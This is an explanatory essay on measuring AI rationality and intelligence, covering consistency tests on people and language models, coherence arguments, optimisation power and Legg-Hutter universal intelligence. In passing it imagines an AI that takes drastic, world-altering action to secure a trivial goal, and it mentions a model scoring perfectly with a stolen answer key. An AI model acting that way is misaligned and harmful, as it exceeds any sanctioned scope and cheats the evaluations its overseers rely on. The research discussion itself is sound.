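The strongest evidence that the index measures something useful comes from a study of people. In a short online exercise, Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. The participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. They averaged 0.881 on the index, so they wasted up to 12% of their budgets. Among the people who ran their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and occupation. Adding further controls, such as past income, hardly changed the estimate. This is a correlation, however, and people with savings may simply get more practice at this sort of choice.

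Few consumers pass a longer test outright. *GARP-EFM* (2026) re-examined 154 consumers who had each faced 50 budgets, and only 20 satisfied GARP exactly.

The first language model tested this way scored higher than people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or a stranger, or meat and tomatoes, and they repeated each series 100 times. GPT-3.5's average index was between 0.997 and 0.999. In a parallel experiment, 347 Americans were split between the same task and two variations, and those given the same task averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test is hard to pass by choosing at random, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

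The researchers then changed the prompt to state how many points one unit cost instead of how many units one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but GPT-3.5's average score fell to about 0.9 for three of the four kinds of choice and to 0.698 for sharing money with a stranger. Its averages also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when it had to choose from eleven set options instead of dividing the points freely. People's scores fell less under both changes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar wording made the model fall back on phrases common in its training text, such as a 50-50 split. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but sensitivity to wording has remained a problem in tests of its successors.

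### Fitting utilities to newer models

Most recent studies ask models to compare outcomes directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Since a model may answer differently when asked again, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the answers:

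P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the gap is zero, the probability is one half.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles like the one in the delivery slots fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas a model choosing at random between each pair would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

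Their method makes the models look more decided than they may be. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a model with no preference still had to pick one. The researchers then counted decisiveness as a sign of completeness, though they granted that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. They also asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model always picks the first option, its pooled answers split evenly, which looks the same as indifference between the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness by how much probability a model puts on the permitted answers, so a model can score well by following instructions.

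Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reused some of the 500 outcomes in a harder test. They rewrote each outcome in seven grades, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of these ladders after checks. A model then compared every grade with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing the outcome should never fall as the grade rises. On average across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the series:

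| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped all of these models except GLM-4.5. Larger models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two grades of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

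This test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven grades counts as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. It is also lenient, because a model that ignores the grades entirely would produce a flat line and pass. This matters for the ranking because Opus 4.6 came top, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that consistency comes with scale than it is evidence of which model is the most consistent.

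Random slips could explain some of these failures. To test whether they explain all of them, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items on four subjects. They found more contradictions than any single ranking with independent random noise could produce. In dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better than one did. A committee voting by majority can produce the same kind of cycle, even if every member is consistent. But for Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on three of the four subjects.

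Two of those four subjects, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, were matters of fact, and the contradictions appeared there too. The model's choices about city populations form cycles because it doesn't know the populations well enough. Some of the cycles in the moral dilemmas may likewise reflect poor judgement rather than conflicting values.

Newer models are still inconsistent on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of dilemmas, varying the seriousness of the stakes and the order of presentation. A model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 cases. GPT-5.2 was consistent on ten of the twelve sets, and no model was consistent on all twelve.

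Models do better on tasks with explicit sums of money. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that the models that reasoned before answering complied most. When not told what to aim for, these reasoning models tended to pick the gamble with the highest average payout. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still strongly preferred a known 50-50 chance to a gamble with unknown odds when the average payout was the same.

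Expected utility requires consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences, and a trader can exploit inconsistency in either. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, the model gave 40.00% to a range just below zero, 38.33% to the range just above it, and 81.67% to the two together. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, a trader can buy the first two tickets from the model for 78.33 cents, sell it the third for 81.67 cents, and keep about 3 cents whatever the share does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a *Dutch book*. Averaged over 100 cases, the best guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2.

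The models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is some of the best evidence that consistency goes along with competence in AI. But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without being competent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

Some benchmarks test economic rationality more broadly. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) splits it into many small elements, tests 14 models on them, and proposes a report card whose weights the user supplies. *STEER-ME* (2025) covers microeconomic reasoning. A report card shows more about what a model can do than a single index does, but it can't produce an overall ranking until someone chooses the weights.

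### A perfect score from one line of code

The main objection to using consistency as a measure of intelligence is that a trivial program can be perfectly consistent. One example is a program that always spends half its budget on each good. With 12 to spend, it buys (6, 3) at prices 1 and 2, and (3, 6) at prices 2 and 1. In each round the other bundle would have cost 15, which is over budget, so the two choices don't contradict each other. The program stays consistent over any number of rounds and at any prices, because spending half on each good always maximises the product of the two quantities. It therefore scores exactly 1, higher than GPT-3.5 and much higher than the average Dutch adult.

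The half-and-half program also passes two additional checks. Choi and colleagues noticed that someone who put every point in the same account would score 1 while often buying the more expensive chance of the same prize. So they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, but the program still scores 1 because it treats the accounts alike. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, and found correlations between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −1 for the program.

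The program in the Dutch experiment makes the same sensible choices as a cautious investor whose utility is the logarithm of the payout. But it cannot do anything else, and it would divide its money the same way if one of the goods were poisonous. The test allows any utility function, so the result doesn't depend on how difficult or absurd the program's goal is. The test also cannot separate a system's goals from its competence. Andrews, who would like developers to use these tests in training, lists this first among their limitations and recommends them only alongside other measures.

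A system that faces fewer kinds of choices can also pass the test more easily. A calculator can't make inconsistent choices between meat and tomatoes because it never chooses between them, while a large language model can be asked about almost any topic, in many different wordings. A difference between their scores would reflect the range of questions more than the systems themselves.

### Whether capable agents have to be consistent

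Consistency could still be necessary for intelligence. If every highly capable agent had to maximise expected utility, a system that failed the test could not be highly capable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarises the usual argument for this requirement in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. On this argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation, so a capable agent would surely switch. Some people went on to infer that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, consistently doing whatever makes its favoured outcomes more likely.

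Shah rejected that inference because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the function need only rate the history that actually happened above every other. A lottery, for example, maximises a function that rates its winning numbers highest. So the theorem cannot show that a consistent system will be goal-directed.

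Every history fits some utility function, but people can still fail the budget test because economists restrict what the utility may depend on. In the table above, it could depend only on the quantities of the two goods. If it could also depend on the round, the choices would be consistent, since the chooser might like (2, 5) in the first round and (5, 2) in the second. The test can therefore detect inconsistency only if whoever runs it decides which differences are allowed to matter. That decision is usually easy with groceries. It is less obvious with a model that answers differently after a change of wording, though few users would accept the wording as a good reason for a different answer.

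Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it overlooks a connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this connection as a pressure toward goal-directed behavior rather than a proof of it. An agent that wastes resources by its own standards has a reason to change, and one that doesn't change will tend to lose out to others that waste less. The Dutch households fit this argument, since the less consistent ones had less wealth.

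The pressure to be consistent depends on whether anyone exploits the inconsistency and how much the losses matter. A firm will notice if its software keeps paying to swap delivery slots and ends up with the one it started with, and simulated businesses can be used to measure such losses. But hardly anyone could profit from a model's contradictory views on athletes and executives. An agent can also stop a loss without changing its preferences, by refusing to repeat the same cycle of trades. We should therefore expect consistency mainly where inconsistency causes significant losses, which is roughly what the studies of language models found. The capable models were most consistent when choosing between explicit sums of money and less consistent in hypothetical moral choices.

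The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further than Shah and denied that the theorems show what people cite them for, namely that an agent violating the axioms will follow a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents satisfying the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The claim about dominated strategies needs a separate argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

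Suppose an agent prefers a painting plus $10 to the painting alone, but has no preference between a violin and either of them. This gap in its preferences is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the violin and the painting, it would prefer the painting plus $10 to the violin. An agent with such a gap seems vulnerable to a money pump. It could swap the painting and $10 for the violin, then swap the violin for the painting alone, losing $10 through two trades it had no objection to.

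Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After trading the painting plus $10 for the violin, it refuses to swap the violin for the painting alone. It avoids the loss without ranking violins against paintings. A commenter on Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title plainly wrong and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. The policy does require the agent to remember what it turned down, and from the first swap onwards the agent acts as if it preferred the violin to the painting. But it could just as reasonably have kept the painting and the $10, so its behaviour does not show that it preferred the violin all along. Thornley seems to be right that avoiding sure losses does not require a complete set of preferences.

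The tests on language models have mostly been unable to detect such gaps. Chawla and colleagues note that models often decline to choose between two options, especially in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. Their study forced a choice, as did those of Mazeika and Ajayi. A better test would let the model answer "no preference" and then improve one option slightly. If the model then chose the improved option, it had been indifferent. If it still had no preference, its ranking would be a partial ordering, and any utility function fitted to its forced answers would include comparisons the model never made.

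## Scoring a result by how improbable it is

Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, needs a ranking of outcomes but not a utility for each one. The ranking must not contain cycles. *Optimization*, a post from earlier in 2008, gives the example of three gene variants that beat one another in a circle. Natural selection can go round such a circle indefinitely without getting closer to a goal.

### Counting the outcomes at least as good

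The calculation has three steps. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst by the system's own preferences. Then take the baseline distribution (the probabilities the outcomes would have if nothing were steering towards the goal) and add up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the one the system reached. Finally, take minus the base-2 logarithm of that total:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

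Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. If a system's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages their scores.

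Rescaling utilities doesn't affect the score, because they don't appear in the formula. The score also accounts for difficulty, which average utility ignored. Of the two chess programs, one beats beginners nine times in ten and the other beats Kasparov one time in ten. If random legal moves would beat a beginner once in 1,024 games and Kasparov once in 2¹⁰⁰, a win is worth 10 bits against the beginner and 100 against Kasparov, and any other result scores zero. The second program then scores slightly higher, averaging 10 bits to the first program's 9.

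In principle, this puts a chess program and a delivery van on the same scale, despite their different goals. But a system's goal also limits how high it can score. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. It can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone. A low score may therefore mean that the system is weak, or only that its goal is easy to achieve.

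### Choosing the baseline

The 8 bits in the first example depended on all 1,024 outcomes being equally likely. Suppose the outcomes are beaches where a raft might land, and the current alone would carry it to one of the four best half the time. A steersman who lands on the fourth-best beach then scores 1 bit instead of 8.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the baseline as our beliefs about what will happen if we do nothing, or take some default action. A commenter there points out that this leaves a lot open, using the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If the baseline covers every way the world could be, pressing the first scores vastly more than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press. If the baseline is a random choice of button, the first scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. The commenter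 also notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A good baseline would reflect this, but to draw one up we must already know which things are hard to achieve, which is close to what the measure was supposed to tell us.

It can also be hard to decide what the system's absence would mean. We can replace a delivery van's driver with one who turns at random, but for an engineer in a large company, it is less clear whether to imagine the job unfilled or done by someone else. Yudkowsky partly avoids this difficulty by speaking of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers, since producing a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science.

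Another commenter objects that if the baseline is made of beliefs, optimisation disappears as we learn more, because someone who understands a chess program completely will not be surprised when it wins. The reply is that the score measures how surprising the win would be if there were no optimiser, and understanding the program doesn't change that. Yudkowsky therefore counts a program that plays provably perfect checkers as the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, no matter how mechanically it plays.

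### Luck and easy problems

Somebody who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests treating the score of a single result as the optimisation that happened on that occasion, and reserving "optimisation power" for the average over everything the system might have achieved. A lottery player scores 20 bits one time in a million and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.00002 bits. Averaging corrects for luck, but it requires many repetitions or a good model of the system, and we often have neither.

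A system that picks at random from 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average, rather than zero, because some of its picks will be good ones. Scores also add up across independent tasks, so a robot that solves a puzzle with eight possible states earns 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 for two. We have to divide by the number of puzzles to avoid rewarding the robot merely for doing more of them.

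Averaging doesn't help when the advantage is reliable but has little to do with intelligence. Suppose someone gives the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now reliably bring about many things that Einstein can't. This is a version of Hanson's objection about wealth. Yudkowsky replied at the time that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in any one domain.

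A harder case for the measure involves two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file of a good song. More outputs qualify, so success scores less. It would score 9,999,979 bits if there were two million such files. Yet a few lines of code can print ten million ones, and hardly anyone would call that a greater achievement than writing a good song.

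Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the short program is obvious to people. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random files and be told whether each was right. In his view, impressiveness is different from optimisation but has to be built out of it.

The comments under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) include a similar example that depends less on what impresses people. It compares two tasks. The first is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known number, which takes one subtraction. The second is to choose true or false for each variable in a long logical formula so that the formula is true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. If the number has 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and only one solution, a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either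 task, so each scores 1,000 bits. The commenter concludes that the chance of succeeding at random is a poor guide to how sophisticated a method is.

I think this objection succeeds against optimisation power as a measure of intelligence, but not as a measure of results. Yudkowsky in effect replies that subtraction and logic differ in the effort needed to find the answer, which the score deliberately leaves out. He meant to account for effort by dividing the score by the resources used.

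### Small gains and large ones

A ranking of outcomes doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly scores 1 bit, the same as making a coin land heads.

The delivery van example shows that this can distort comparisons. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and keep their earlier utilities of 10 for delivery today, 6 for delivery tomorrow and 0 for a lost parcel. Delivery today then scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, delivery tomorrow scores 0.58 bits, and a lost parcel scores 0.

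| Driver | Average utility | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always delivers tomorrow | 6 | 0.58 bits |
| Delivers today half the time, otherwise loses the parcel | 5 | 0.79 bits |

The second driver gets the higher score but serves the van's goal less well.

*How to measure optimisation power* raises the reverse case, an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and says that such an AI is nothing to fear. One reply is that this mismatch is due to the problem rather than the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The reply is correct, but it means that a user can't tell from the score alone how much the hundred bits are worth.

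Rankings are also awkward for systems that act over time. As *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) observes, there is no way to add up a series of ranks. One can judge the series by its worst, best or median state, but the choice is arbitrary, and an agent judged by its worst state would do best just by keeping things from getting worse. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would allow addition, but it would mean assuming that the gaps between consecutive states are all equal.

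### Repairs and what they cost

For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky himself suggests scoring the plan instead of the result. The score depends on the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. If one plan in eight has at least the fast road's expected utility of 7, choosing the fast road scores 3 bits. The score is the same on any permissible utility scale, and buying a winning lottery ticket scores no higher than buying a losing one, because the two plans were equally good.

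This version needs a utility function, a probability for each plan's consequences, and a way to count plans. The count depends on how plans are divided, since listing the slow road separately for each possible choice of lane would change the total. The probabilities are also a problem, as *Optimization* acknowledges. If the system understands the world better than the observer does, its best plans may look mediocre, and the observer will underestimate the system. The main sign of this would be that the system keeps doing better than the observer expected.

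The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a version that ranks whole policies and gives shorter programs more weight in the baseline. The score is the length in bits of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system, minus the bits needed to describe the goal and the system's starting beliefs. If the program takes 500 bits, the goal 100 and the beliefs 50, the score is 350. Kosoy looks for the goal and beliefs that make the score as high as possible. A contrived goal such as "do exactly what this system does" doesn't help, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the system.

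Kosoy's version handles the ten million identical bits well. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can print them, so the score falls from 9,999,999 to a hundred at most. A song would score higher if no short program could write one as good. But no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. The measure also gives perfect chess a low score, because a program that searches every line of play to the end is short, though far too slow to be practical. Kosoy's second version also penalizes computing time and memory, but someone has to decide how heavily to weight each.

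*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a version of the original formula that includes utilities. It replaces the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as the result with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes, measuring utility from the worst outcome. In the van example, today contributes 10 of the total 16, so it scores 0.68 bits. The change was meant to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best. But tomorrow, the second-best outcome here, scores 0 bits whatever its utility, because the only worse outcome contributes nothing to the total.

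Like the 0-to-1 scale for utilities, this measure depends on which outcome counts as the worst. Adding the van crash with utility −90 and zero probability changes today's share to 100 out of 286 and raises today's score to 1.52 bits. This imaginary disaster raises the van's scores towards the ones based on ranking alone, although according to the post it could make the score arbitrarily low. The objection is still sound, because an event that can't happen should not affect the score.

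### Six conditions and a seventh

A sequel three months later asked whether any measure based on utilities could avoid these faults. It considers measures that take a baseline distribution, the distribution an action produces and a utility function, with finitely many outcomes, and it sets six formal conditions:

- *Continuity.* Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
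- *Scaling.* Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number has no effect.
- *Translation.* Adding the same number to all the utilities has no effect.
- *Zero.* An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores 0.
- *Monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- *Averaging.* If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores.

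Yudkowsky's original measure satisfies scaling, translation and averaging but violates the other three conditions. The van's two drivers are a counterexample to monotonicity, and the random picker's score of 1.4 bits violates the zero condition. The measure also violates continuity. If the utility of delivery tomorrow rises gradually from 6 to 10, the score for delivery today stays at 1.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then suddenly drops to 0.58.

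The theorem is that a measure satisfies all six conditions if and only if it is expected utility, rescaled so that the baseline scores zero. The unit of the scale may depend continuously on the baseline and the preferences. The simplest example of a unit is the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. For the van, the baseline's expected utility is 5.33. If the unit is the difference of 10 between "today" and "lost", always delivering tomorrow, which has a utility of 6, scores (6 − 5.33)/10, or about 0.07.

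The six conditions can therefore hold together, but they conflict with a seventh, informal condition that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should provide some insight that expected utility doesn't, and it should not react to things like the imaginary crash. Nobody can prove that a formula is uninteresting, so the sequel calls its result only moderately strong evidence that the seventh condition fails. An ingenious choice of unit might still be useful. But anyone hoping to get a new quantity from utilities, as the bit came from probabilities, will probably have to give up one of the six conditions.

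Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up averaging. His measure finds the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would raise expected utility to the level the action achieved. It expresses the size of that change in bits of relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The driver who always delivers tomorrow scores about 0.02 bits. A matching rule for actions that lower expected utility gives the unreliable driver a score slightly below 0, so the two drivers are now in the right order. However, this method can no longer score a single outcome, only a whole distribution.

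### Maximising utility as shortening a description

Another way to connect utilities with bits doesn't involve a baseline. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) showed that maximising expected utility is the same as making the world easy to describe in a suitable code. In his example, the code uses short messages for worlds with a house and long ones for worlds without, so turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description.

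To find the code for any utility function u, first turn the utilities into probabilities, so that better outcomes are more likely:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

The most efficient code for these probabilities uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, which is log₂ Z − u(x). Averaging over what an action leads to gives:

average length = log₂ Z − expected utility

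No action can change Z, so the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest average description.

With the van's utilities of 10, 6 and 0, Z is 1,024 + 64 + 1 = 1,089, and log₂ Z is 10.09. The messages take 0.09 bits for today, 4.09 for tomorrow and 10.09 for lost. The fast road, with its 70% chance of today and 30% chance of a lost parcel, averages 3.09 bits, and the slow road takes 4.09. The fast road therefore takes exactly 1 bit less on average, which matches the gap between their expected utilities of 7 and 6.

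The derivation holds for any finite set of outcomes, but it does not solve the measurement problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that if we double the utilities, the gap between the two roads becomes 2 bits, although the van's preferences are the same. These bits are just units of utility, so their size is arbitrary.

Wentworth values the equivalence for a different reason. The average length is the sum of the unpredictability of the outcome and the distance between the actual distribution and the one built into the code. An agent that can't reduce the unpredictability can be seen as making the world resemble a particular model. Commenters noted that this is close to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who also writes preferences as a probability distribution.

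They also questioned whether narrowing down the state of the world is a good guide to achievement. Typing a chosen string of 100 digits picks out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, which is 332 bits. If someone's wealth could be any whole number of dollars up to a trillion, reaching exactly a trillion is only 40 bits, though it is considerably harder. Another example is a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row, another wants them in the left column, and a third wants them in the top row. Each wants a single arrangement, but filling the top row takes far more lifting.

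Wentworth answers the second example by saying that lifting matters because energy is scarce and has other uses. If the description covers the whole world instead of just the wall, energy spent on the top row cannot be used to shorten the description elsewhere. This is reasonable in theory, but it makes the measure much less practical, because scoring the wall now requires describing everything else the energy could have done.

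### What can be calculated for AI systems

Optimisation power is easy to calculate on a test where chance has a known success rate. On a multiple-choice exam with 100 questions and four options for each, random guessing gets everything right once in 4¹⁰⁰ attempts, so a perfect paper scores 200 bits. The chance of guessing at least 90 correctly is about 7 in 10⁴³, so a model with 90 right answers scores about 140 bits. The last ten answers add about 60 bits but only ten points to the mark. The score still measures performance on only one exam, and a model using a stolen answer key would also get 200 bits.

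For open-ended work, an evaluator can estimate the baseline by sampling random attempts. If one in a thousand does as well as the system, the score is about 10 bits. Sampling quickly becomes impractical as scores rise. Confirming a score of 40 bits would take around a trillion attempts, and random characters will almost never produce a useful program. Evaluators therefore need a baseline more capable than random output.

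*OPT-BENCH* (2026) compares an agent with a baseline version of itself that can't see its earlier solutions. Both make repeated attempts at improving machine-learning solutions and solving hard combinatorial problems, and the benchmark counts the tasks on which the full agent does better. This comparison isolates what the agent gains from feedback. It doesn't measure how capable the underlying model is, since a stronger model also has a stronger baseline. The count also leaves out how much better the full agent does on each task. An evaluator could recover some of that information by recording how often the baseline's attempts match the full agent's result. If one attempt in 32 did, the result would score 5 bits.

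*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) also uses a logarithm, but it compares the resources, such as energy, that a random walk and a living organism would each use to reach the same goal. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the random walk's use divided by the organism's, so an organism that spends 100 units of energy where a random walk would spend 10,000 scores 2. The paper applies this measure to biological cases, including amoebae that move in response to chemicals. A larger problem doesn't by itself raise the score, but both quantities have to be estimated.

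*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a measure that doesn't require a goal. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. If an agent chooses equally often among four actions and each reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is 2 bits. If its actions make no difference, its empowerment is 0. Researchers can estimate empowerment from records of what an agent did, without knowing its preferences. But the measure doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so an agent that deletes files in a controlled way may score as high as one that repairs them.

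*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to score whole AI systems in bits. It measures how many bits someone would have to supply for a system to reconstruct a given target, with the task, interface and computing budget held fixed. If a system can narrow a chess move down to two equally likely candidates, one more bit is enough to identify it. Qin and Zhang tested this on reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, questions answered with the help of retrieved documents, and the compression of stories by meaning. Adding components such as tools or retrieval reduced the number of bits in all five settings. The experiments were small and controlled, and they required a target that the researchers already had. The method therefore suits a chess move someone has played or a protein someone has sequenced better than a task such as designing a better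 engine, where success may mean producing something that nobody had thought to use as a target.

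## Averaging performance over many environments

A chess program's optimisation power at chess does not measure how well it would do at other tasks, so a measure of general intelligence has to combine results from many tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a formula that specifies which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

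### Rewards and program lengths

In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. A more flexible agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

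The rewards take the place of instructions. As Legg and Hutter explained in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), a trainer can't describe a goal to a dog in words but can reward the dog for reaching it.

The total reward in each environment is capped at 1, however long the interaction lasts, which puts every environment on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap also avoids a separate decision about how to weight late rewards against early ones, because the size of each reward already reflects that weighting. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. This is an expected utility, but the environment sets the utilities, so the arbitrary scale of an agent's own utility function doesn't matter.

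Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, and simpler ones count for more. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

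The weights come from information theory. K fair coin tosses have a probability of 2^(−K) of spelling out a particular K-bit program. Universal intelligence, Υ, is therefore roughly an agent's expected reward in an environment whose program was chosen by coin tosses.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and an IQ test would mark that answer wrong.

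Although nobody can calculate Υ exactly, it ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that remembers which action paid best after each observation will outscore one that acts at random. An agent with a longer memory does better still, since it can learn to alternate between two actions. One that also plans ahead will give up a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, climb up, and earn a larger reward on the way down. Deep Blue scores below all three learners because the rules of chess take a long program to describe and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments.

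AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It starts by weighting every computable environment as the formula does, updates these weights as it gains experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but suggested that some learning algorithms might do about as well as people, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

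### Two agents and two languages

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with complexity 2 and a market with complexity 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0.

The complexities depend on the programming language, known as the reference machine. A different language might have a short command for markets and none for mazes, so that the two complexities swap:

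| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, market 5 bits | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156 |
| Maze 5 bits, market 2 bits | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 = 0.053 | 0.5/32 + 1.0/4 = 0.266 |

A leads in the first language and B in the second, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

In this example, switching languages changed the complexities by only 3 bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so the weights changed by a factor of eight. Computer scientists often treat the choice of language as unimportant because any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator, so switching adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice could affect rankings, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

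### How much the language can change

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the choice of programming language can make almost the whole score depend on one environment. For any environment, one can design a language in which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other working program begins with ten zeros. That environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together weigh less than a thousandth. If it is a game of chess with a reward of 1 for a win, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, almost the maximum.

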